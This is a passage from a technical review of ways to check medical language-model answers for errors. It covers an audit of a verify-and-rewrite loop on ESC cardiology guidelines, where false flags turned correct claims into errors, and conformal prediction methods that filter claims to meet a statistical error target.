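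Doctors do not seem alert enough to make up for this. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on a trial that randomly gave 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, either error-free suggestions from GPT-4o or suggestions with serious errors inserted. According to Ashoo, the physicians with the flawed suggestions scored 76% and the others 90%. Because assignment was random, this is firmer evidence than CORA's that wrong advice misleads doctors, but the trial does not test whether links to sources reduce or worsen the problem.

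Experiments with explanations address that question more directly. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 medical students and found that misleading explanations reduced their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, also warns that explanations can increase trust in incorrect recommendations. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised people's trust in a model's answers even when chosen at random. The participants were not experts and only reported their trust, so doctors choosing a treatment may behave differently.

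Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should warn when the search found little, show whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject, and require a check before the doctor changes an answer. The required check looks the least promising, because their physicians had to rate every citation first and still abandoned 15 correct answers. Showing whether a source proves the answer is more useful, but it needs a verifier that can distinguish the two cases. The Munich verifier misses about half of the faulty claims.

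They also propose an experiment that would separate the effects. Doctors would see correct and deliberately incorrect recommendations, each with a source that proves it, a source that is only on the same topic, a source that contradicts it, or no source. Adams and colleagues have shown that a trial of linked claims can recruit 356 clinicians. With that many participants, researchers could compare how often a link leads doctors to accept an error with how often it helps them accept good advice.

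## An audit of the verifier's own mistakes on cardiology guidelines

A verifier's false flags are especially harmful when the system rewrites every flagged claim. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, adapted the loop that Vladika and colleagues built for oncology and then checked every flag by hand. Fewer than half of the flags marked a real hallucination, and some of the false flags led the system to replace correct claims with wrong ones. The paper reports that the loop cut hallucinated content roughly tenfold, but judging by its own figures, the reduction was much smaller, probably about a third.

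### How the experiment worked

The 160 questions concern four guidelines that the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) published between 2021 and 2025. Half of the questions are about the newest guideline, on valvular heart disease. A hundred questions describe a patient, using details from published case reports, and the other 60 ask for facts such as a threshold. Rufana Baghirli, a practising internist and one of the three authors, approved all the questions.

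The loop has the same steps and three-round limit as the oncology loop, but the generator, GPT-5.4, is not given the guideline before it writes. It drafts six or seven sentences, under instructions to be specific and not to hedge. GPT-4.1-mini, a much cheaper model, splits the draft into claims and uses five retrieved passages to label each general statement about the guideline as supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrites the answer to fix the refuted claims.

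Only a "refuted" label triggers a rewrite, so unverifiable claims reach the user unchanged. When a question describes a patient, the loop automatically labels every statement about that patient unverifiable. It therefore does not check a conclusion such as "this patient should have surgery", which may be the most important sentence in the answer.

Masimov and colleagues compared four ways of searching the guidelines. The first used long passages, such as whole tables, and the second used short ones, such as single recommendations. The third and fourth also used short passages, but the third searched only the right guideline and the fourth only the right section of it. Three runs of each produced 1,920 final answers from only 480 first drafts, because in each run the verifier checked the same drafts with all four search methods. One wrong claim in a draft can therefore be counted up to four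 times.

### What the flags turned out to be

The verifier flagged 606 claims in the first drafts. The researchers compared each one with the guideline and put it into one of four classes. Many flags concerned the same claim in different runs or settings, so the table also gives the number of distinct claims.

| Class | Flags | Distinct claims | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True hallucination | 284 | 59 | The claim contradicts the guideline |
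| Verifier error | 235 | 75 | The claim agrees with the guideline |
| Cross-source | 50 | 18 | The guideline does not contradict the claim, and another source supports it |
| Version mismatch | 37 | 8 | The claim follows a different version of the guideline |

Flag precision ranged from 44.7% to 50.6%, depending on the search setting. Short passages from the right section of the right guideline gave the best result. That setting required knowing which section each question came from, so a hospital would have to ask the doctor for the section or have a program guess it.

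Precision also depends on what counts as an error. A claim that follows an outdated guideline is wrong for a doctor treating a patient today, and the researchers count such claims as errors when they appear in final answers. Adding them to the true hallucinations raises overall flag precision from 47% to 53%. Counting each distinct claim once lowers it to 37%, because real hallucinations received more repeated flags than correct claims did.

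A mismatch between the reference and the answer can cause far more false flags than it did here. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026), a verifier flagged 116 values for the band gap, a property of semiconductors, but 107 of them were correct. The models had given measured values, while the database held calculated ones, which are systematically lower.

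### A second opinion on the same decisions

To test the verifier further, Masimov and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same instructions and passages and had it judge all 606 flagged claims, plus 300 that the verifier had labelled supported. The two models agreed on 74.2% of the decisions, with a kappa of 0.505. GPT-5.4 refuted 234 of the 284 claims classed as true hallucinations (82%), which suggests that most of them were classed correctly.

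It also refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the audit had labelled correct. Either both models made the same mistake on those claims, or the human label was wrong. There is some reason to suspect the labels, because Baghirli reviewed the 62 distinct claims that looked like hallucinations and moved three to another class, but the paper describes no similar clinical review of the verifier-error labels. Her review could therefore lower the number of hallucinations but not raise it. If all 113 disputed claims were wrong, flag precision would be 66% instead of 47%. The researchers list these cases for re-examination.

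GPT-5.4 is not a fully independent judge, since it also wrote the drafts and may accept its own mistakes. A language model can agree with experts much more closely on an easier version of the task. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged whether a cited reference supported a clinical claim, and its agreement with the majority of three medical experts reached a kappa of 0.79. GPT-4.1 was given the reference, whereas the cardiology verifier relied on a search that could return the wrong passage.

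### How a false flag becomes a real error

Suppose a guideline recommends a full dose of a drug for most patients and half the dose for people with kidney disease. The draft correctly gives the full dose for a patient with healthy kidneys, but the search finds only the passage about kidney disease. The verifier labels the claim refuted and gives "the guideline recommends half the dose" as its reason. GPT-5.4 receives that reason with an instruction to fix the problem, so it halves the dose. In the next round the verifier compares the new claim with the same passage and accepts it.

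The audit tracked what happened to each distinct claim after a flag:

| Outcome | 59 hallucinations | 75 correct claims flagged by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ended correct | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened until the verifier accepted it | 8 | 17 |
| Became wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the flag | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged when the rounds ran out | 6 | 8 |
| Outcome varied between runs or settings | 2 | 5 |

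The loop turned about two correct claims into errors for every five hallucinations it corrected. It weakened another 17 correct claims without making them wrong, which is safer than introducing errors but makes the claims less useful to the doctor.

The final answers still contained 76 claims that the verifier refuted. Of these, 27 were correct and 49 were errors. Correction had introduced 17 of the 49 errors, or 35%. Another 26 were hallucinations from the first draft that the loop never fixed, and the remaining six were outdated claims or new errors.

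The 35% probably understates the damage. It covers only claims that the verifier was still refuting at the end, so it would leave out the halved dose in the example. Elsewhere the paper mentions 44 flagged claims that correction harmed. If all 44 stayed wrong in the final answers, correction caused more than half of the known errors. The loop ended with no refuted claims in 85% to 95% of cases, but this is not very reassuring, because it can happen when the answer contains the verifier's mistake as well as when the answer is correct.

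A better verifier would prevent some of this. GPT-5.4, used as the judge, would not have flagged 45.5% of the 44 claims. The model that does the rewriting could also have more freedom to reject a flag. *VERGE* (2026) describes a similar loop that extracts symptoms of bowel cancer from clinical notes. Of the 367 claims that its verifier sent back, 61.6% ended with their original label. Another 16.1% switched back and forth until the five-round limit and went to a person for review. Human review is slower than an automatic rewrite, but it keeps the disagreement visible.

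### One run compared with three

A single run flagged 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 distinct hallucinations, depending on the search setting. Three runs combined flagged 71% to 80%. Within each setting, more than half of the hallucinations caught were flagged in only one run, and about 12% in all three. Masimov and colleagues therefore recommend running the pipeline three times where recall matters. At less than two cents per answer, the extra cost would be small.

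A proper test of that recommendation would check one draft three times, but in this experiment GPT-5.4 wrote a new draft in every run. If the second run's draft did not contain a particular error, the verifier had nothing to flag, yet this counts as a miss in the figures. Catching an error in the third run's draft also does not help a doctor who reads the answer from the first run, unless both drafts contain it.

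The verifier probably caused part of the variation. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), four language models judged identical answers ten times each, at the setting that should make their output most repeatable. On one set of questions, one model changed only 0.13% of its verdicts, while another changed up to 9.7%. For the main judge, the rate rose to about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. A slightly wrong threshold is a close call of that kind, so checking the same draft repeatedly might well catch more errors, though how many more is unknown.

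The audit covered only flagged claims, so the recall figures also leave out every hallucination that no setting flagged in any run. The paper reports that the four search settings together caught all 59 hallucinations, which is true by definition because only flagged claims could be counted.

### Testing the tenfold reduction

The headline compares 284 hallucinated claims in the first drafts with 32 final answers that contained a genuine error. These are different units, because one answer can contain several wrong claims. The final answers contained 49 genuine errors, so the number of wrong claims fell from 284 to 49, a reduction of 83%, or nearly sixfold.

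Both counts include only errors that the verifier flagged. To estimate how many it missed, Baghirli reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had labelled supported, without seeing any model's verdict, and found five wrong. Three were among the 11 claims that the second judge had refuted, all of which were in the sample. The other two were among the 89 claims sampled from the 289 that the second judge had not refuted. After weighting for the uneven sampling, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims are wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. Applied to 14,274 accepted claims, this implies about 452 wrong claims that were never flagged, with a range from 95 to 963.

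The next table is this reference's own calculation, not a result of the study. It adds the missed errors to the flagged ones, before and after correction.

| | Fewest missed errors | Central estimate | Most missed errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong claims the verifier missed | 95 | 452 | 963 |
| All wrong claims before correction | 379 | 736 | 1,247 |
| Share that the verifier caught | 75% | 39% | 23% |
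| All wrong claims after correction | 144 | 501 | 1,012 |
| Reduction | 62% | 32% | 19% |

On the central estimate, the verifier caught about 39% of the wrong claims and the loop removed about a third of them. Even in the most favourable column, the reduction is far less than tenfold. Vladika and colleagues found a somewhat higher recall, roughly 50%, on new oncology questions, but the range here is so wide that the two verifiers could be equally good.

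The paper also states that the pipeline reduced genuine errors in final answers to 1.7% (32 of 1,920). This figure also excludes the errors that the verifier accepted. The central estimate is about one such error for every four answers, so probably closer to 20% than 2% of answers contain a wrong claim.

The central estimate is fragile. More than two thirds of it comes from two wrong claims among 89, and one clinician judged both. Every claim in her sample had passed the verifier, and no known errors were added to test how many she would catch. Doctors can also disagree about such judgements. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), two physicians reviewed 300 model responses about revised guidelines and disagreed about the clinical correctness of 14% of them. Those responses included more difficult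 cases than usual, but 14% is still several times the 3.2% from Baghirli's review.

Other gaps in the data mean the estimate could be too high or too low. Nobody reviewed the claims labelled unverifiable, which also reached the user, so the verifier may have missed more errors than the table shows. But if the 113 disputed claims were real hallucinations, the share it caught would rise from 39% to 47%.

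The weighting also lowers the estimate of how many missed errors a second verifier could catch. The judge had refuted three of the five errors in the blind review, so the researchers suggest that using several verifiers could catch most of the remaining errors. But the sample contained every disputed claim and fewer than a third of the others. With the proper weights, disputed claims account for only about a third of the missed errors. It still makes sense for a doctor to check the disputed claims first, since 27% of them were wrong, compared with 2% of the others.

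### Shifted thresholds, not inventions

Most of the hallucinations were close to the guideline text. Of the 59 distinct ones, 25 (42%) had a wrong number, such as a shifted threshold or dose. Another 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, such as "is recommended" where the guideline has "should be considered". Eight gave the wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence, and six applied a correct statement to the wrong group of patients. Only six cited a part of the guideline for something it does not contain.

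The five errors in the blind review were similar. Two answers gave 175 beats per minute as the threshold for an episode of rapid atrial rhythm, but the guideline gives 170. Another answer left 130 mmHg out of a blood pressure target that includes it. Masimov and colleagues call this drift, in which the model reproduces a value from an older guideline, a neighbouring threshold or a similar group of patients.

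Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions in which one option followed the current guideline, one followed an outdated version, and two followed neither. GPT-5 chose the current option 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% and one of the other two 2.9%. Its accuracy also declined gradually for newer guidelines. However, a multiple-choice test gives a model little opportunity to invent anything, so it cannot show how often models do so in free text.

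Drift is probably harder for a doctor to notice than an invented treatment, because the answer looks familiar and is nearly right. A program can catch it more easily. According to the researchers, a simple check comparing the numbers and the wording of recommendations with the retrieved passages would have caught four of the five errors in the blind review.

The error counts also weight every mistake equally. A threshold that is off by five beats per minute may rarely change a treatment, while presenting an optional treatment as a firm recommendation could lead a doctor to use it unnecessarily. The study does not estimate how many of the errors would have harmed a patient, so its results cannot be used to set c in the release rule.

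### When correction adds more errors than it removes

GPT-5.4 wrote without retrieval so that the researchers could study naturally occurring hallucinations. A hospital would probably give the generator the guideline passages before it writes, which lowers the base rate of hallucinations. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* tested this on questions about a German guideline for oral and maxillofacial surgery. Retrieval cut hallucinations from 42% to 4%, as scored by an automated judge.

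When drafts contain fewer errors, false flags make up a larger share of the verifier's flags. On the central estimate, about 5% of the claims in the cardiology drafts were wrong. The verifier flagged only about 2% of the correct claims, but there were about 19 correct claims for every wrong one, so half of its flags were still false.

A different verifier would not necessarily have better flag precision. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that the best published checkers average about 79.5% on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that pairs claims with source documents. The score is the mean of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. If both rates were 79.5% and 5% of claims were wrong, only 17% of the flags would be right. Their system counts a contradiction only when two models agree on it. This reduces false flags but lets more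 errors through.

Polat and colleagues give a formula for the error rate after correction. In simpler notation it is

e × (1 − d × r) + (1 − e) × f × h,

where e is the base rate, d is the share of wrong claims that the verifier flags, and r is the share of those that the rewrite repairs. For correct claims, f is the share that the verifier flags and h is the share of those that the rewrite makes wrong. The left-hand part is the errors that remain, and the right-hand part is the errors that correction adds.

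The cardiology study gives rough values for all five. The base rate is 4.9%, d is 39%, and r is 78% if a weakened claim counts as repaired. Leaving aside the cross-source and version-mismatch flags, the verifier wrongly flagged 1.7% of correct claims, and the rewrite spoiled 20% of those. The formula gives an error rate of 3.8% after correction, a reduction of about a quarter. This is a little less than the one-third reduction in the table above, partly because the 3.8% includes spoiled claims that the verifier later accepted.

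With the other values unchanged, the benefit disappears at a base rate of about 1.1%. Below that, the loop adds more errors than it removes. If retrieval cut the base rate from 4.9% to 0.5%, the loop would raise it to about 0.7%. The break-even point is uncertain, mainly because d is, and lies between about 0.6% and 1.9% over the range in the table. The other values might also change with retrieval, since the remaining errors would be different.

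Results from other fields show that this can happen. Polat and colleagues tested their loop on 35 physical constants. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 got all of them right without the loop, but with it their accuracy fell to 97.1% and 94.3%, respectively. Every new error occurred because the loop flagged a correct value as wrong, and the drop disappeared for these two models once the researchers corrected an outdated reference value.

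Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found the same effect when models reconsidered their answers without outside evidence. Llama-3.1-70B first answered 89% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions correctly. On a second attempt, it corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, but it ended with 37 fewer right answers because it had started with many more right answers than wrong ones.

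Retrieval may not bring the base rate in medicine that low. Zeng and colleagues gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a clinically correct recommendation in 91.6% of cases and included every important part of the revision in 77.9%. The questions were chosen because the guidance had changed, so these rates do not apply to ordinary questions. They do suggest that a verifier would still have some errors to catch, particularly soon after a guideline changes.

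A hospital that already uses retrieval should therefore measure how often its verifier flags correct claims, and how often the rewrite introduces errors into them, before it allows automatic correction. If its base rate is near the break-even point, it could leave the answer unchanged and show a doctor the flag and the guideline passage.

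## Filtering claims to a statistical error target

Deleting a doubtful claim is less risky than rewriting it, because deletion does not add a new statement to the answer. The layer then needs only a threshold, which a statistical technique called conformal prediction can choose to meet the hospital's or school's error target. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) showed how to apply this technique to the claims in a language model's answer. The guarantee is mathematically sound, but it holds only on average and only for questions like those used to set the threshold. Meeting the target can also require deleting most of the answer.

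### How the method sets the threshold

The method needs a number of answers, n, in which people have marked every claim true or false. These are the calibration answers, and the threshold comes from them in four steps:

1. The verifier gives every claim a correctness score.
2. For each answer, the method finds the lowest threshold above which every claim is true. This is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or the lowest possible score if no claim is false.
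3. It sorts these n values from smallest to largest and takes the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In each new answer, the layer keeps only the claims that score above that value.

Suppose a calibration answer has four claims, scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, and only the 0.70 claim is false. The answer's value in step 2 is 0.70. The 0.60 claim is true, but any threshold that removes the false claim also removes this one.

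The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, every claim left in a new answer is true. It requires the new question to be exchangeable with the n calibration questions, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 questions is equally likely. The new answer has its own unknown value of the kind found in step 2, and exchangeability makes that value equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values. The chance that it is no higher than the kth smallest calibration value is therefore k/(n + 1), and step 3 picks the smallest k that makes this chance at least 1 − α. Whenever the new answer's value is no higher than the threshold, every claim above the threshold is true.

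The guarantee holds regardless of how good the verifier is. It would hold even if the verifier gave random scores, but the layer would then have to delete nearly every claim.

With 19 calibration answers, n + 1 is 20. Suppose the 18th value is 0.88 and the 19th, the largest, is 0.94. The table applies three targets to the earlier draft about the Ebola vaccine, whose claims scored 0.97, 0.92 and 0.20.

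| Permitted error rate | Position in the list | Threshold | Claims kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20 × 0.90 = 18 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 5% | 20 × 0.95 = 19 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 1% | 20 × 0.99 = 19.8, rounded up to 20 | none | 0 |

There is no 20th value, so the filter can meet a 1% target only by deleting every claim in every answer. A finite threshold at that target requires at least 99 calibration answers.

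Conformal papers use "coverage" to mean the share of cases that meet the guarantee, but the word otherwise means the share of questions answered. For filtered answers, "all-true rate" is clearer.

### What the first experiments kept

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's biographies, its answers to questions people had typed into Google, and its solutions to competition mathematics. They labeled the claims in 50 answers of each kind themselves, because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. To score a claim, they had GPT-4 answer the question five more times and counted how many of the new answers supported it.

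Before filtering, 25% to 30% of the biographies had no false claims. The filter raised this to about 80% by removing around half of the claims. On the Google questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims by roughly 15 percentage points. On mathematics, removing about a tenth produced the same increase.

One of the mathematics examples would make a decent hint for a student. Asked to evaluate i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1, GPT-4 got the middle term wrong and answered 3i instead of i. The filter deleted the wrong step and kept the correct working for the other two terms, which would leave a student one step to do. In another example, the filter deleted an entire biography of a Colombian high jumper, and the reader got only a suggestion to use a search engine.

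The guarantee applies to the list of surviving claims, which GPT-4 then turned back into prose. Mohri and Hashimoto have to assume that this step neither adds nor drops a claim. A hospital could avoid the assumption by showing the list itself.

### An average can hide a weak specialty

Suppose 80% of a hospital's questions concern cardiology and 20% concern rare metabolic diseases. If 95% of the filtered cardiology answers are free of false claims but only 70% of the metabolic ones are, the overall rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The hospital has met its target even though 30% of the filtered answers about metabolic diseases contain a false claim.

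This happens when the same score means different things in different specialties. If the verifier gives high scores to false claims about rare diseases, a threshold that suits cardiology lets them through. Testoni and Calixto found that semantic entropy worked far better in some specialties than in others, which suggests that such differences are common.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect on multiple-choice exams, where the method keeps a set of answer options and the guarantee is that this set includes the right one. With one threshold for 16 subjects, the method met the target overall but kept the right option too rarely in Clinical Knowledge and more often than necessary in Professional Medicine.

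The same thing happens with medical images. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025), a model sorted skin lesions into seven conditions. The overall guarantee held, but the prediction sets included the right diagnosis too rarely for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and more often than necessary for ordinary moles. Pooling several hospitals can also hide a failure, because an excess at one hospital can offset a shortfall at another (*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, 2026).

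### Letting the threshold or the target vary

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) makes the threshold depend on the question. The designer lists the groups that matter, such as medical areas, and the method fits the threshold by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average. The guarantee then holds within every listed group but does not extend to unlisted ones. No method can give a useful guarantee for every individual question without strong assumptions about the data.

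The test used GPT-3.5's biographies of 8,516 people, grouped by how many readers each person's Wikipedia page had. A single threshold led to more errors for obscure people. The group-based thresholds met the target in every group because they kept fewer claims about obscure people and more about famous ones.

Their medical test used questions from MedLFQA, a collection of consumer health questions, with answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. At a fixed target of 90%, the filter kept an average of only 24% of the claims with Mohri and Hashimoto's score, and 39% with a learned mixture of four scores.

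Cherian and colleagues also propose relaxing the target when meeting it would remove too much of the answer. For each question, the method picks the strictest target expected to keep at least 70% of the claims and reports that target to the user as a probability. In the medical test, these probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched how often all the remaining claims were true. For a question about how often a person needs a shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed almost the whole answer, but a 63% target kept nearly all of it.

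A patient should not simply accept the 63% answer, since more than one in three answers with that label contain a false claim. But the label is the calibrated probability that the release rule requires. If the harm from a wrong answer is more than about six times the benefit of a right one, the rule would release none of the answers in this test.

GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled each claim true or false by comparing it with a reference answer, which for many questions was also written by a language model. The guarantee therefore concerns agreement with GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgement, which can be wrong. A hospital would want clinicians to label the claims in the calibration answers, which is much more expensive.

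Requiring every claim to be true may also be too strict for long answers, because one false claim counts as much as ten. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) reused Cherian and colleagues' medical data to control the share of retained claims that are false. This is mathematically harder because a stricter score threshold can raise that share. For example, if only the second-highest-scoring of four claims is false, keeping all four gives 25% false claims and keeping the top two gives 50%. Their method stayed within every target tested and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. A 5% target would suit background reading but would be risky for dosing instructions, because the one false claim in twenty could be the dose.

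Rubashevskii and colleagues remove the need to list groups. Their method converts each question into numbers that represent its meaning, then trains a small neural network on part of the calibration data to predict the threshold that similar questions tend to need. It uses this prediction to rescale the scores and runs the usual procedure on the rest of the calibration data. The overall guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly, because the network affects only how evenly the errors fall across topics.

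They tested it on eight non-medical topics, such as landmarks and films, with 300 answers per topic and a target of 80%.

| | One threshold | Cherian and colleagues | Adaptive method | Separate threshold per topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, average distance from the target | 3.6 points | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Mistral 7B, all-true rate for landmarks | 73.3% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 80.1% |
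| Gemma 3 12B, average distance from the target | 6.5 points | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B, all-true rate for artworks | 65.1% | 81.8% | 81.2% | 80.0% |

The average distance counts rates above and below the target equally. All of Cherian and colleagues' rates were above 80%, whereas the adaptive method fell slightly short on some topics, to as low as 77.7%. A hospital that cares more about errors than lost claims might reasonably prefer Cherian and colleagues' version if it can sort its questions into groups.

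Neither version makes the answers much more useful. With Mistral 7B, the single and adaptive thresholds each deleted about 82% of the correct claims and left fewer than four claims per answer on average. Mohri and Hashimoto had kept about half of all claims at the same target, but they used a different score and a much stronger model, GPT-4.

### Answers that are correct because they are empty

An answer with no claims contains no false ones, so the usual measure counts it as correct. Suppose the filter handles 100 answers with a 90% target. It removes every claim from 40, leaves only true claims in 50, and leaves at least one false claim in 10. The measure counts 90 answers as correct, which meets the target. But only 60 users receive any information, and 10 of them, about 17%, receive something false.

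*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces measures that expose this. The non-empty rate is the share of answers with at least one claim left, and a second measure is the all-true rate among only those answers. Sufficient correctness is the share of answers that still contain enough correct information to answer the question. A conditional version includes only questions whose unfiltered answer was sufficient, which separates information lost to the filter from the generator's failures.

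They applied these measures to systems that give the generator a reference document, as most clinical and classroom systems would. The data were biographies of 601 people with their Wikipedia pages, about 1,000 competition mathematics problems with background notes, and 1,000 Google questions with a passage that contains the answer. The generator always received the right document, so search errors did not affect the results. OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano split the answers into claims and labeled each one true or false.

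At strict error targets, the filter removed every claim from many answers and kept few of the true claims, whichever verifier supplied the scores. Filtering also can't add information that the generator left out. Giving the generator the reference document helped much more with missing information. On biographies of little-known people, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave sufficient answers about as often with the document as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did.

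Chen and colleagues note that the conditional measure was consistently at least as high as the plain one, and they sometimes take this as a sign that filtering preserves useful content. But their formula makes this inevitable, because the conditional measure divides the same number of sufficient answers by a smaller total. A large gap between the two measures shows that the generator often failed before any filtering, not that the filter preserves useful content.

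Disagreement between labellers limits how literally anyone should take a 95% target. Two graduate students each labelled 200 claims from the biographies. They agreed with gpt-5-nano on 76.5% and 77.0% of the claims, and with each other on 73.0%. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model is about as reliable as one student. However, if labellers disagree on about a quarter of claims, an answer that one labeller considers entirely true will often contain a claim that another considers false.

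### When the generator or its errors change

Chen and colleagues then deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption. They set thresholds using Mohri and Hashimoto's hand-marked GPT-4 answers and applied them to answers from small open models. For comparison, they also set thresholds using 50 answers from the same open model being filtered. With the GPT-4 data, the all-true rate could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict, and the drop was large on mathematics.

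When Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, some entailment models still met the error target despite the shift, but they did so by deleting far more true claims. Their advantage was smaller when Llama 3.2 3B wrote the answers. People had marked the GPT-4 answers, while gpt-5-nano marked the others, so part of the shortfall may reflect stricter marking rather than the change of generator.

A hospital should not reuse a threshold with a new generator. After each upgrade, it would need a new set of marked answers before the guarantee applied again.

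In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, which gpt-5-nano wrote and redrafted until the model rated each mistake as one it could have made. The all-true rate fell sharply as the share of planted errors rose. On mathematics, where a false claim may differ from a true one by a single digit, the rate fell quickly even at 10%.

This test is harsh because, if one claim in ten becomes false, most ten-claim answers contain an error, and the filter fails on every answer where it misses a false claim. Real systems rarely deteriorate so suddenly, and their errors are not selected to be convincing. But most hallucinations in the cardiology audit were also close to the guideline text, so the planted errors are of a fairly realistic kind.

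Planting errors in the calibration answers too restored the guarantee, but only when there were enough of them. With 25% planted errors in the test answers, 10% in the calibration answers left the all-true rate well below target. Raising the calibration share to 25% restored the guarantee, but made the threshold so strict that the filter removed every claim from many more answers. A hospital would also have to guess in advance how many such errors to expect.

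A shift in the mix of questions is a milder change and has a better remedy. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives calibration questions more weight the closer they are to the new question. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, this came nearer to the target than the standard method, particularly when the shift was large. It would probably do little after a change of generator, because the weights depend on the questions and not on the model that answers them.

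### A small verifier is often enough

Chen and colleagues' results on computing requirements are more encouraging. On the biographies, an entailment model that compared each claim with the whole reference document matched or beat language models that rated the claims. Larger language models were not reliably better raters. Qwen3-0.6B did as well as Qwen3-32B, which has more than fifty times as many parameters. On mathematics, the language models kept more true claims than the entailment model, perhaps because checking a step takes calculation as well as comparison with a text.

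The paper reports that the entailment model needs more than 100 times less computation than a language model, but its own estimates are lower for the models it compares directly. The entailment model, a 184-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, needs about 29 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b and 67 times less than Qwen3-8B. Both ratios would exceed 100 if the language model rated each claim five times and averaged the results, as in some of the experiments. Even a 29-fold saving would make it practical for a school to check every claim. EduGuard, the programming tutor, already uses a DeBERTa model for this.

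The language models were better raters when they gave a number instead of a yes or no. Averaging several ratings and showing the models the reference document also helped. Asking them to reason step by step did not consistently help.

### How many local answers to mark

The guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets as well as over questions. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object that a clinic calibrates only once and then uses the same threshold for thousands of patients. If its calibration set happens to contain unusually easy cases, the threshold will be too low for every later patient.

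They demonstrated this by classifying images of colon tissue with a target of 90%. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibration sets gave a true rate below 85%. With 200 images, this no longer happened. They did not test language models, but the formula they cite for a single calibration set does not depend on the type of data. For a 90% target, it gives these chances:

| Calibration cases | Chance that the true rate is below 85% |
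| --- | --- |
| 10 | 20% |
| 19 | 20% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

The 19 answers in the worked example are therefore enough to calculate a threshold but too few to make it reliable. Kladny and colleagues consider the guarantee for a single set useful only when the set is very large. The size needed depends on how much error a clinic can tolerate. About 200 answers make a five-point shortfall unlikely, but making a one-point shortfall similarly unlikely would take several thousand.

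Recalibrating on local data can address both this problem and a change of setting. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a model to find tumours in tissue slides from three clinics and applied it to slides from two others. It missed the error target at the new clinics, but met it after they recalibrated the model with 1,000 images from those clinics. Their study predates Kladny and colleagues' critique, but a local set of 1,000 cases is also large enough to answer most of the objection.

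Skipping this step can leave coverage far below the target. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease, models with a 90% target included the right outcome for only 22% to 25% of patients from a different hospital. Detectors without a guarantee can also get worse in a new domain, but a stated target makes the failure obvious once someone has labelled some local cases. The study recommends conformal prediction partly because it can warn that a model is being used outside the population it suits.

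Marking 200 answers with seven claims each takes up to 1,400 judgements. Fewer may be enough, because the value in step 2 depends only on the highest-scoring false claim, so a clinician can mark each answer's claims from the highest score down and stop at the first false one. But a separate guarantee for each of ten specialties would take about 2,000 answers, and there may not be enough questions about rare diseases. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a hospital with that much marked data might do better to use it to improve the model.

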